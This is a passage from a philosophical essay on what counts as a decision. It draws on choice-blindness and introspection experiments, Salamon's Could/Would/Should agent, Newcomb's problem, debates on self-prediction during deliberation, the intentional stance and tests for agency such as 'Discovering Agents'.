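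Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when every later sign of detection is counted. Independent raters found the reasons participants gave for the swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that could only have come from the original choice, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

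Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers have widely replicated it, including in studies of consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms.

Researchers now seriously disagree about whether participants in these experiments miss the swaps at all. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a screen, and eight times showed each person the wrong picture as their choice. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified 84 per cent, including about five in six of those they had let pass. Their pupils also widened at the wrong pictures, whether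 or not they objected. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment.

These are good reasons not to assume that people who say nothing about a swap have missed it, but they are weaker evidence that Johansson's participants had noticed. Grassi and colleagues used no card trick, and their eight swaps gave people more opportunity to become suspicious than Johansson's three. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants could later identify only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils still widened, but pupils can respond to things a person isn't aware of. Social pressure might explain why people who noticed said nothing, but *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no support for the idea that a tendency to comply with social demands explains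 the effect.

The dispute matters more for self-knowledge than for deliberation. Of the ten people who never objected, eight told Grassi and colleagues that they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. People can therefore justify a choice they never made whether or not they have noticed the swap, so a fluent justification is poor evidence that the stated reasons produced the choice. They may still have had reasons for picking the original face, since the swap came after that choice and reveals little about what happened before it.

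### What Al would learn

Recording people's thoughts before and during a choice might reveal more than asking about them afterwards. Al, an imaginary alien on her first visit to Earth, tries this to learn how humans make decisions. She asks people to think aloud as they choose, writes down what they say, and works out a theory of human decision from her notes. Has she discovered how humans decide?

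Her notes have one advantage over Johansson's interviews: nobody has swapped anything before the speaker gives a reason. But people giving a running commentary could still be mistaken about what is moving them. To check, Al would need to compare what they say with the pattern of their choices.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, made a comparison of this kind, although their participants reported after choosing rather than while choosing. In the main experiments, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. The options differed in nine features, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much it had actually mattered. The average correlation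 between the reported and inferred weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

Participants might have inferred these weights by remembering what they had picked. Morris and colleagues therefore showed all of a person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurately describing how that person had chosen. The observers were less accurate than the choosers, which suggests that the choosers had some direct knowledge of their own minds. The choosers were much less reliable about how they had combined the features, or whether they had ignored some, than about the weights. The shortcuts they reported were weakly related to those they seemed to have used.

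This is encouraging for Al, though a short list of labelled features probably makes introspection easier than it is in most of life. She would learn a lot about what matters to people but less about how they use it to choose. She might also be surprised by how little they weigh. Only 40 per cent of participants seem to have weighed all the features together, and in the studies of homes about half relied on a single feature. McCall and Lowe's Jane, who carefully weighs beach life against saddle sores, may not be typical. But someone who picks a home for its kitchen has still considered a feature and treated it as a reason, so they have deliberated, if only briefly.

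Choices that leave nothing in her notes are a bigger problem for Al. If the neighbour thinks aloud at the fork, he talks about the quarrel. If Al asks him to talk about the road instead, she may cause the very deliberation she hoped to observe. Her method collects choices that come with thoughts about the options, so she is likely to conclude that human choices in general do. Her theory could be right about the woman but not apply to the neighbour.

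### A brain without a decider

Tom James, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, also recommends studying decisions by having people think aloud. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (*Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, 2026), he treats a decision as a private experience, which people can describe more fully in their own words than by pressing a button. But he denies that this experience causes the action.

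James's argument relies on a comparison that Daniel Dennett used for the self. Moving part of an object changes its centre of gravity, but nobody can move the object by changing its centre of gravity first, because the centre is only a description of how the mass is arranged. James thinks decisions are descriptions in the same sense. Activity in nerves and muscles produces both the movement and the experience of having decided on it, so the two occur together and the decision seems to cause the movement. He argues that if only physical things cause physical things, a decision can't move an arm.

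James uses a robot that Pfeifer and Verschure reported in 1992 to show how behaviour could look decided without a process of deciding. The robot has a few simple reflexes, such as turning towards a target when it detects one and backing away after a collision. In an ordinary room it moves around without following the walls. When the experimenters put most of the targets in small alcoves along the walls, it begins to follow them, as if it had adopted a strategy, although nobody built wall-following into it. In *We do not have a decider in our brain*, an Indiana University news article about his work, James says that decisions certainly exist as a useful way to describe behaviour, but he rejects the inference that the brain has a separate deciding process.

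The causal part of the argument is the weaker part. A philosopher who thinks that everything is physical can say that a decision *is* some of the brain activity James describes, just as the heat of a stove is the motion of its molecules. Heat can burn a hand even though it is molecular motion. Likewise, if decisions are brain activity, they can cause actions without a soul.

James expects the brain's workings to resemble the behaviour they produce as little as the robot's reflexes resemble a strategy. He may be right about many quick responses. He also doubts that brains need internal representations of the world, but the devaluation experiments seem to count against this. Vázquez-Millán's students pressed one key less after being told that its prize would cost them money, before they had lost any by pressing it. This is hard to explain unless they had stored what each key would bring, and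 the robot's reflexes include nothing comparable. James also limits his argument to fairly simple tasks that don't involve lengthy reasoning or simulation, so it doesn't show that the woman at the fork had no process of deciding.

Many decision neuroscientists think even quick choices involve a process of deciding. The leading theory is that the brain accumulates evidence for each option until one total reaches a threshold, which triggers the response. Researchers developed this account largely with perceptual judgments, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, looked for neural signatures of the same process in 49 adults making free choices between two options. If free choices do work this way, the brain has something that could fairly be called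 a decider, though a race to a threshold doesn't sound much like weighing reasons.

An intermediate position is that deciding and acting are two modes of one integrated neural system, a proposal that Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022) investigate in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*. If the proposal is correct, James would be right that the brain has no separate compartment for deciding, but wrong to conclude that it has no process of deciding, because a system can carry out a process without having a separate part for it.

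### Deliberation on standby

Pettit uses the idea of virtual control to keep deliberation central to human action while accepting that people often don't deliberate. *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* (Pettit, 2024) applies the idea to someone who travels home from work by habit. Deliberation has virtual control of the trip as long as the traveller will notice a wrong turn and then start working out how to correct it. By this test, deliberation probably had virtual control of the neighbour's drive, although he gave no thought to the road.

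Pettit also understands active deliberation broadly. It can rely on presumptions that the person never spells out, and it need not end in an explicit verdict that one option is best. He leaves open whether any automatic human actions are entirely outside the control of deliberation, but he is certain that animals perform actions over which deliberation has neither active nor standby control.

The experiments give this idea some support. In the time-pressure experiments, a habit produced the wrong response and a slower process corrected it, roughly as Pettit describes. But the correction took time, and a driver may have passed the junction before it comes. Choice blindness is harder to reconcile with the idea. Johansson and colleagues conclude that people usually fail to notice they have got the wrong outcome, even with the photograph in their hands, while Grassi and colleagues conclude that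 people often notice and carry on anyway. Perhaps they would be more alert if the choice mattered to them, as getting home does. However, when Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance of winning a €50 voucher, it made no clear difference to how often they objected.

A defender of the deliberation requirement has to choose how strictly to read it. If the deliberation must actually happen, then the neighbour didn't decide. That conclusion is tolerable, since people also unlock their front doors without choosing to. It is harder to accept for a driver who swerves left round a dog rather than right, or a shopper who takes the usual coffee without looking at the others. People call these choices and expect to be able to ask for the reason.

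How many human choices involve deliberation depends on what one counts as a choice. James counts every eye movement across a menu, and every adjustment of the muscles that keep the diner upright. By that standard, almost no human choices involve deliberation. If one counts only the occasions when people were unsure what to do, most probably do. The common complaint that the strict requirement excludes most human choices is therefore true only if "choice" is defined broadly, and the experiments don't provide a percentage that would settle the question.

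If, instead, standby deliberation is enough, the neighbour's drive counts as a decision because he would have deliberated if something had gone wrong. But a navigation program can follow a stored route, compare it with the car's position, and calculate a new route when the two differ. If a decision requires only a routine with a monitor and a slower backup, the program meets the requirement. So might a trained network that normally acts without searching ahead, provided its engineers gave it a search to fall back on. The requirement would then be a functional test, based on what a system's parts do rather than how closely they resemble a human mind.

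Pettit can answer that the backup must itself be deliberation, and that recalculating a route is not deliberation because the program doesn't treat anything as a reason. This excludes the program but creates another problem. Suppose a horse that has pulled a cart home along the coast road for years takes the fork out of habit, and the same kind of process turns the horse and the neighbour. On this reading, the neighbour decides and the horse doesn't, only because the neighbour has an ability that he didn't use. But the requirement was supposed to be about the process, and his process resembles deliberation no more than the horse's does.

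Unused abilities can matter. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has some control of the car even in a lesson where she never touches it, and if the learner hits something, people will reasonably ask why she didn't brake. But she didn't decide on each of the learner's turns. Similarly, virtual control may better explain why the neighbour can be asked to account for his route than how he could have decided on it.

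## The abstract definition: considering, forecasting, choosing

On the abstract definition, the neighbour or the cart horse made a decision if something in them forecast where each road would lead and chose on that basis. An unused ability to deliberate makes no difference. People who think about how to design artificial agents have tried to state this definition precisely enough to implement it.

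Anna Salamon gave one of the barest versions in 2009. Her Could/Would/Should agent, or CSA, runs an algorithm with three steps:

1. It lists alternatives a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, which it labels as actions it "could" take.
2. For each action aᵢ, it estimates a payoff U(aᵢ), which it labels as what it "would" get if it took that action.
3. It searches through the payoffs and takes the action with the highest one, which is the action it "should" take.

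The woman at the fork fits this description if she lists the motorway and the coast road, estimates their payoffs as 7.5 and 8, and takes the coast road.

Salamon points out that one can build a CSA around any made-up list of actions and payoffs. A program might give "take the motorway" a payoff of 3 and "fly home" a payoff of 900, and then try to fly. This is partly a strength, because a definition of deciding should also cover deciding badly. A driver who believes a false rumour about roadworks still decides. But a program that gets its payoffs from a random-number generator hasn't forecast anything, so it has the form of a CSA but doesn't meet the abstract definition.

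### Choice machines

Salamon's CSA closely resembles the "choice machine" that Drescher (2009) describes in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. A choice machine selects an action by how desirable things would be if it took that action, while a situation-action machine follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A". A speaker quoted by ArtsJournal compares the situation-action machine to a person who keeps a list of such rules in their wallet and obeys them without knowing the reason for any of them.

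Both machines might follow the same policy. An engineer could forecast once how the two roads will compare and then give a car the rule "on weekday evenings, take the coast road", which the car follows without making any forecast itself. The outcome-devaluation test helps to tell the two kinds of machine apart, because a choice machine will change its behaviour as soon as it learns that an outcome has become worthless, while a situation-action machine needs a new rule.

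Drescher illustrates choice with a computer program that simulates a small world. The program specifies how the world starts and how to calculate everything that happens next, so only one course of events is possible. An agent in this world has fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would make it fall, and it moves right because it prefers the fruit. Drescher thinks people do more or less the same when they choose. One objection is that no choice occurs because the result was already settled. Drescher replies that a computer adding up a list of numbers really does add them, even though only one total was possible.

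The comparison with addition shows that a process can really take place even if its result was inevitable. It doesn't show that this process deserves the name "choice". McCall and Lowe would deny that it does, because the agent never had two physically open courses. But the process does affect what happens. In the simulated world, forecasting the fall helps prevent it, and an agent that forecasts correctly will reach its goals more often than one that moves at random or a fatalist that sees no point in doing anything.

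### Walking or taking the bus

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) set three conditions for agency. An agent must be able to build a world model, which is internal information it can use to predict the effects of its possible actions. It must be able to use the model to evaluate alternative actions. And it must be able to reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

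Their example is someone who can walk to campus or take the bus. Getting wet counts as −10 and exercise as +5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it stays dry. With a 0.8 chance of rain:

EU(walk) = 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

If only these things matter, the bus scores 0, because it brings neither a soaking nor exercise, and it is the better option. More generally, if the chance of rain is p, walking scores 5 − 10p, so walking is better whenever p is below 0.5.

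To make this comparison, the commuter has to use the same information about the world more than once. Adlam and colleagues describe this as copying the world model and simulating a different action in each copy. Uncertainty about the rain requires more copies, since walking in the rain and walking in the dry are separate scenarios. This copying is central to the argument that a purely quantum system could not be an agent, though it is easy to overlook because ordinary computers copy information so readily.

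Adlam and colleagues admit that people rarely do such precise calculations and sometimes fail to take the best option. Their third condition requires only the ability to take the best option reliably. They also allow the selection to be partly, but not entirely, random, and they take no side on whether the agent or its world is deterministic.

Requiring a world model excludes the program with random payoffs. But these are conditions on agency, and they are too strict in two ways to define a decision. First, they require the agent to choose the best action. Adlam and colleagues describe a robot taxi, of a type AI textbooks call goal-based, that compares routes until it finds one that will get it there on time. It has considered, forecast and chosen, even if a better route exists. Second, they require the agent to perform the action. Someone who has become paralysed overnight and doesn't yet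 know it may weigh up getting out of bed or staying there, and settle on getting up. They have made a decision, although they can't carry it out.

### The action that will not happen

Salamon defined CSAs because she found their usefulness puzzling. She divides the puzzle into four pieces:

1. CSAs are common. People, some other animals, and programs that play games or draw up schedules all have roughly this structure, which suggests that it is useful.
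2. The obvious explanation fails. One might think that an agent faces several real options and does well by picking the best. But a CSA is a deterministic physical system. It goes through a single sequence of movements, and we describe some of them as examining alternatives and others as acting.
3. Real CSAs presumably don't use arbitrary labels. The "woulds" that a chess player works out must have some useful property, but it isn't clear what the property is or how to program it.
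4. Calculating a "would" seems to involve an impossible world. If an agent is bound to take a₁, then to ask what would happen if it took a₂ is to ask what would happen if something impossible happened.

The evidence that CSAs are common is weaker than it looks. People wrote the programs and may have modelled them on how they believe they think, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that such beliefs are sometimes wrong. The animals might also have inherited the structure from one common ancestor, in which case it evolved only once.

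The impossible worlds are a more serious problem. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* raises it for an algorithm in a virtual world much like Drescher's. The algorithm will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what "would happen" if it selected another.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a navigation program has a complete description of itself and proves from it that it will select the coast road. If the program then assumes that it selects the motorway, the contradiction lets it validly derive useless forecasts, such as that the motorway takes no time, or that it takes a year.

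This problem arises when a system's world model includes the process that produces its own choice. Chess programs avoid it because the rules of chess specify what follows from each move without describing the computer. An ordinary navigation program also avoids it, because its map contains roads and traffic but not the program itself.

### "Could" as a label

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains the word "could" by describing how simple planning programs work. One kind of program starts from the present state and collects every state it finds a way to reach. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. Once the collection includes the goal, the program has found a plan without making any of the trips.

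The program must treat its basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search through. It can then label the consequences of those actions as reachable too. You can throw a rock, and a thrown rock will break the window, so you can break the window. *Possibility and Could-ness* suggests that human brains do something similar, and that the feeling that you could do something is what having labelled it reachable feels like. People also label some things impossible, and when they hear that the world is deterministic, they conclude that every action except one is impossible. This seems to contradict their feeling of freedom. Yudkowsky thinks there is no contradiction, because the labels are part of the search and not of the physical world.

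On this account, someone standing on a cliff can truthfully say "I could jump", meaning that they would jump if they wanted to, even if it is physically impossible that they will ever want to. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from the "could" in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a probability, not that the speaker would have a heart attack if they wanted to.

The phrase "if I wanted to" needs some care, however. You would believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia if your state of mind were different, but, as Schwarz observes, you can't believe it just by deciding to. So Schwarz counts as options only what some available decision would bring about, where a decision is available if suitably different beliefs and desires would lead to it. Yudkowsky's label fits the looser definition of an option as an action that the system *treats* as one it could take.

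In a discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky insisted that choosing doesn't require that one could physically have chosen otherwise, and said that a person who deliberates is choosing just as much as a calculator is adding. One reader replied that someone could just as confidently say the same process is not a choice. The reply is fair, since no observation could settle what to call the process. But the abstract definition requires only that the process differ from reacting by rule, which it does whatever we call it.

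### Predicting is not choosing

Salamon's impossible worlds seem less strange from the agent's point of view. Until the agent finishes comparing its options, it doesn't know which one it will take, so each is consistent with everything it knows. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a search algorithm. All but one of the outputs it considers will turn out to be counterfactual, but the algorithm can't identify the exception until it finishes running.

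Deciding is different from finding out what one is going to do. Imagine a calculator whose rule for 2 + 2 is to display whatever it is going to display. Both 4 and 5 would satisfy that rule. An ordinary calculator has to produce the sum, so only 4 is right.

The rule "Do what I predict I will do" has the same fault. A navigation program that follows it could predict that it will take the motorway or that it will drive into the sea, and either prediction would be correct because the program would act on it. Anyone who could make the program predict that it will drive into the sea could make it do so.

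People often know what they are about to do, but usually because they have already decided. Their prediction comes from the choice, so it can't be the basis for it. The forecasts in the abstract definition must therefore be about what each action would lead to, not which action the agent will take. The agent has room to decide because it doesn't yet know which option is best.

### What to hold fixed

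An agent that doesn't know what it will do can consider both roads without contradicting itself, but it still needs a way to work out where each would lead. Causal graphs provide one. In the graph for Blaisdell's rats, no arrow runs from the light to a tone that the rat produces itself. An agent can treat its own action the same way, setting it to each option in turn and ignoring what actually causes it. The calculation doesn't break the laws of physics, because the model leaves out the link between the agent's inner workings and its action.

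The agent must still choose which link to remove, and in unusual cases this affects what it does. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already simulated you, and has put $1 million in the closed box only if the simulation took that box alone. An agent that sets only its action treats the contents of the closed box as fixed, and takes both boxes because that always yields $1,000 more. An agent can instead set the result of the computation that it and the simulation both run. The contents then depend on that result, so taking the closed box alone looks much better.

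Drescher favours taking one box and argues that people sometimes have a choice about things they can't cause. He concedes that a convincing case would need a theory of what "would" means here, which he doesn't give in the talk.

The abstract definition counts both agents as deciding, since each considered two actions, forecast their results and chose accordingly. Much of what remains of Salamon's puzzle is therefore about how to decide *well*. The definition can rely on clear cases of forecasting without a theory of "would", since people could tell that chess players look ahead long before anyone had such a theory. This answers the objection that we don't know what forecasting is until we have one.

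### Betting on one's own choice

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that while the woman is still weighing up the roads, she shouldn't assign any probability, such as 70 per cent, to her taking the coast road. He assumes that while you deliberate, you must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning you aren't certain you won't take it. He then considers a bet.

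Suppose the coast road is worth 8 to the woman and the motorway 7.5. Somebody offers her a bet that costs 3 and pays 4 if she takes the coast road. She now has four options:

| | Accepts the bet | Refuses the bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coast road | 8 + 4 − 3 = 9 | 8 |
| Motorway | 7.5 − 3 = 4.5 | 7.5 |

Her best option is to accept the bet and take the coast road. The same would be true at any price below 4, because she can make sure she wins. The fair price is therefore the whole prize, and if fair prices measure confidence, she must be certain that she will take the coast road. But then the motorway is no longer a serious possibility, so by Levi's assumption it isn't an option. Only the best options would be left, so a rule for choosing among options would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should assign probabilities to her options.

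In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) criticised earlier versions of the argument. One of his objections, as Levi reports it, is that you might be willing to combine a bet with an action but not to accept the bet on its own, because you doubt that you would go through with the action. Levi answers that you can't have this doubt if the combination really is one of your options. That may be right, but it also suggests that a bet is a poor measure of someone's confidence when they can fix the result, and Levi himself says that the argument depends on treating the two as equivalent.

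Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis and warns that gaps in a person's probabilities would cause trouble elsewhere. The usual definition of conditional probability is an example:

P(o given A) = P(o and A) / P(A)

If the woman can't have a probability for taking the coast road, P(A) is undefined, and the ratio definition gives no probability of her getting home on time given that she takes it. Evidential decision theory needs that conditional probability to calculate expected utility. One way to avoid the problem is to treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than define them by the ratio.

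The probability gaps would also spread beyond the agent's own choices. In one of Hájek's examples, a man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going there, he can't assign one to her worrying either. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could assign probabilities to the man's choice when the man himself couldn't, even though he has better evidence about it.

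In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are ordinary. They imagine a detective, Marple, who is 75 per cent sure that the butler did it until she finds new evidence at lunch. While she paces the garden thinking it over, it would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent sure, and she doesn't yet have a new figure. The old one may still be in her memory, marked as out of date. Liu and Price think that whether to call it her credence is largely a question of terminology.

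Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes a middle position, using an example from Berislav Marušić. Someone who has kept 30 per cent of their past exercise resolutions is thinking about training for a marathon. Another person is fit and determined but has to get a place through a lottery, with a 30 per cent chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first person would be wrong to treat their own effort like a lottery draw, because whether they keep training is up to them. Vavova allows that they can still take their record into account, for instance as a reason to train with friends.

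A navigation program could keep a log showing that it selects the coast road on nine evenings out of ten. The log doesn't interfere with its choice as long as the program compares the roads by travel time and not by how often it has picked them. So the abstract definition doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. Predictions about one's *later* actions, however, can be relevant to a choice, since paying a marathon's entry fee is only worthwhile if one will go on to train. Liu and Price note that defenders of the thesis allow a deliberator to assign probabilities to her actions at other times.

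### A decision as an event with a product

One can also define a decision by what it produces. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (Bergstra, 2018) defines a decision as an event that yields an "outcome", a piece of information that someone can store, such as a plan, a command or a yes-or-no reply. Other people may then put it into effect. If a minister signs an order closing a bridge, the signing is the decision, the order is its outcome, and the empty bridge is its effect.

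Bergstra doesn't require deliberation before a decision. The only alternative considered may have been to put off deciding. But there must have been a period of indecision, however short, in which the decider was aware that a decision was needed or possible, so a spontaneous and unexpected act is not a decision.

Bergstra also distinguishes decisions from choices, which are selections from a fixed menu, and from "action determination", which is working out how to act and immediately doing it. Car drivers do the latter, so by this definition the woman at the fork doesn't decide. A committee that picks one candidate from a shortlist has only made a choice. A higher body makes the decision when it acts on the committee's advice and appoints the candidate.

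Bergstra's definition still requires some forecasting, because the decider must expect the outcome to have certain effects and aim at them. But it doesn't require the decider to compare the effects of different actions. A manager who approves a stack of permits, expecting each to let some building work begin, may be deciding by Bergstra's definition but not by the abstract one. The woman at the fork may be deciding only by the abstract definition.

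Bergstra asks readers to set aside their intuitions about the word "decision". He developed the definition partly to study how organisations outsource their computing, and it suits that purpose because an organisation needs to know which event gave an order its authority and who was responsible. It is less helpful for finding out what the minister was thinking before the signing.

Bergstra's warning against inferring decisions from actions is useful on any definition of a decision. After people have left a burning building, an observer may speak of "the evacuation decision" although nobody made one. Similarly, the neighbour may have taken the coast road without comparing it with the motorway.

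### What the definition leaves out

The abstract definition requires neither consciousness nor language. A system can hold a list of actions, calculate what each would lead to and select one whether or not it is conscious, and the options could be lines on a map or pictures of the two roads. The imaginary alien therefore decides, provided that what it takes in at a glance includes where each road would lead.

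The abstract definition also doesn't require felt effort. People find close decisions hard, but a navigation program compares two travel times in the same way whether they are 41 and 42 minutes or 20 and 60. In humans, the feeling of being in control may still be connected with deciding. Adlam and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulakova and others in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had alternative actions with different possible outcomes. Under the abstract definition, this feeling would be a sign that a person is deciding rather than part of deciding.

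Defenders of the deliberation requirement will object more strongly to two other omissions. The system doesn't have to see any feature of an option as a reason for taking it, as Pettit's deliberator does, or work out for itself how much each outcome matters, as Jane does with her vacations. Someone who accepts the abstract definition can agree that both are important in human life and regard them as particular ways of choosing based on forecasts.

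The definition requires the system itself to do the considering and forecasting. A physicist can calculate where a planet would go if it moved faster, but then the physicist is considering the alternatives. A comment on *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts* uses this requirement to answer the objection that planets would qualify, because nothing in a planet evaluates several possible outputs or predicts their consequences.

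## Whether planets, thermostats and slime moulds would count

Silas Barta raised the planet objection in 2009, in response to Salamon's account of the CSA. He argued that the account fits everything. A planet "could" be in many places, because it would move differently if other bodies had different positions and masses. It "should" go where the laws of motion and gravitation take it, and it does. A pebble also qualifies, because anyone who knows the laws of physics can list things it might do and give a value of zero to everything that would break those laws, so that the pebble always takes the best option.

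On Yudkowsky's account, a person on a cliff "could" jump even if it is physically impossible that they ever will. Barta replied that a planet is in the same position, since it too can follow only one path. If a person can choose despite having only one possible future, then determinism alone can't be the reason a planet doesn't choose.

Physics even supplies something that looks like a preference. Suppose you throw a ball and a friend catches it two seconds later. For every path the ball might have followed in that time, one can calculate a quantity that physicists call the action:

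S = ∫ (T − V) dt

Here T is the ball's kinetic energy, V is its potential energy, and the integral adds up the difference between them over the two seconds. The real path is the one with the smallest action, so the motion can be described as if the ball considered every path and took the one it liked best.

### Where the alternatives are

Other descriptions give the same path. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration gives the path moment by moment, without comparing it with others. If we put a minus sign in front of S, the same path has the largest value instead of the smallest. One of Barta's critics remarked that saying a planet wants to minimise its action is as arbitrary as saying that it wants to be a whale. A planet that wanted to be a whale, but had no way of becoming one, would follow the same orbit. The same laws govern a person falling off a ladder, and we can't learn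 from them what that person wants.

But many descriptions fit a person's choices as well. If we doubled all the utilities of the woman at the fork, she would still take the coast road. Something else must therefore separate her from a planet, and the best candidate is whether the system itself represents the alternatives. A chess program's memory contains candidate moves and a score for each, and an engineer who changes a score can change the move. An engineer couldn't change a planet's path this way, because the alternative paths and their scores exist only in the physicist's calculation.

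One could claim to find such scores in a rock, but only by first working out what a chess program would do. A rock exchanges heat with its surroundings, so it passes through a great many states. One could write a codebook in which its state at noon means "consider moving the knight", its next state means "score 3", and so on. Each further step would need a new entry based on what the program would do, and without the codebook the rock can't be used to choose a move.

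Barta agreed that a rock isn't a computer, since describing it as one requires everything in the ordinary description of the rock plus a lot of arbitrary data. But Barta thought a rock could still be a CSA, because Salamon's definition seemed to require only that one *could* interpret the object as containing alternatives and preferences. The abstract definition is stricter, since it requires the system itself to do the considering.

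Nobody in the exchange had a precise rule for telling when a system represents alternatives. Chess programs are easy cases because their programmers designed them to store each move as a separate item. In a brain, a pattern of activity spread over many cells might represent an alternative or only accompany it. Barta complained that the rules for what counts as evidence here would be messier than Salamon thought, and that still seems right.

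Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer one example of a precise rule. A POMDP is a problem in which an agent must act on a world it can only partly observe. They assume that we know how a device's internal state changes with each input. We then assign each state a belief, which is a set of probabilities about the hidden world. The assignment is consistent if, whenever an input changes the device's state, Bayes' rule gives the new state's belief from the old belief and that input. For the device to count as solving a POMDP, its outputs must also be the best actions for some goal, given those beliefs.

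The internal state of one device that passes is a single number between 0 and 1, which Biehl and Virgo interpret as a probability. The device takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. It never compares the two actions, because somebody worked out the threshold in advance. So the rule can identify beliefs and goals in a system that doesn't consider alternatives.

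The rule also allows goals that exist only in the interpretation, so a rock would pass if we gave it the goal of lying still. But people would fail, because they don't update their beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule or always take the best action. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision, not realism.

### The intentional stance

It may be easier to look at what a system does than to search for alternatives inside it. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to a thing's parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, which is how we predict an alarm clock without opening it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Biehl and Virgo summarise the proposal as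 saying that we should interpret a system as an agent if the intentional stance improves our predictions.

A chess program meets this standard. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from the electrical currents in its chips, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the program wants to win and can see the threat to its queen. A planet doesn't meet the standard, because astronomers already predict its orbit from its position, its speed and the pull of other bodies, and assuming that the planet wants to go that way wouldn't help them.

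A thermostat falls somewhere in between. We can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes it is at 18, and so will turn on the heating. But we predict its behaviour just as well by saying that it turns on the heating below 20 degrees.

One difficulty is that the result depends on who is predicting. A being that could track every particle in a human body would not need to attribute beliefs to humans, but humans would still make decisions if it existed. Dennett answered that such a being would miss real patterns in human behaviour. A more serious difficulty for the abstract definition is that we can predict the neighbour's drive very well by assuming that he wants to get home and believes the coast road leads there, even if nothing in him forecast where the roads would lead.

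### What consistent choices prove

Decision theorists have a more exact way of attributing preferences from behaviour. A representation theorem is a proof that if someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, we can describe that person as maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. It is about choices between gambles with known probabilities, and it has four conditions:

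- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B is between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

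If the chooser meets all four conditions, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the chooser prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility.

We can find these utilities for the woman at the fork. Getting home early is her best outcome and sitting in a jam is her worst, so we can set them at 10 and 0. We then ask her to compare the coast road with gambles between those two outcomes. If she is indifferent when the chance of getting home early is 80 per cent, the coast road has a utility of 8. The motorway gives her only a 75 per cent chance of getting home early, so she takes the coast road.

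The theorem requires only that the chooser choose in this pattern. A box that gave the same answers from a stored list would have the same utilities. Leonard Savage later proved a theorem that also derives the chooser's probabilities from the choices, and it has the same limitation. A consistent chooser therefore acts *as if* it weighed outcomes by their probability, but its consistency doesn't show that it forecast anything.

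Inconsistency also doesn't show that someone made no forecast. People often violate the independence condition, even when they have thought hard about each gamble. If deciding required meeting all four conditions, many ordinary human decisions wouldn't count as decisions.

### Reversing the thermostat

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose testing for agency by changing the world and seeing how the system responds. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might stop the water as well as anything an engineer could make, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

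They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

Go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7  
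Go left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

So the mouse should go right. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. The two figures then swap, so the mouse does better by going left. If it switches after enough trials on the new ice, it is adapting to the effects of its actions.

Another experiment can show whether the mouse wants the cheese or the right-hand square for its own sake. The experimenters make the cheese equally easy to get from either side. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it wanted only the cheese.

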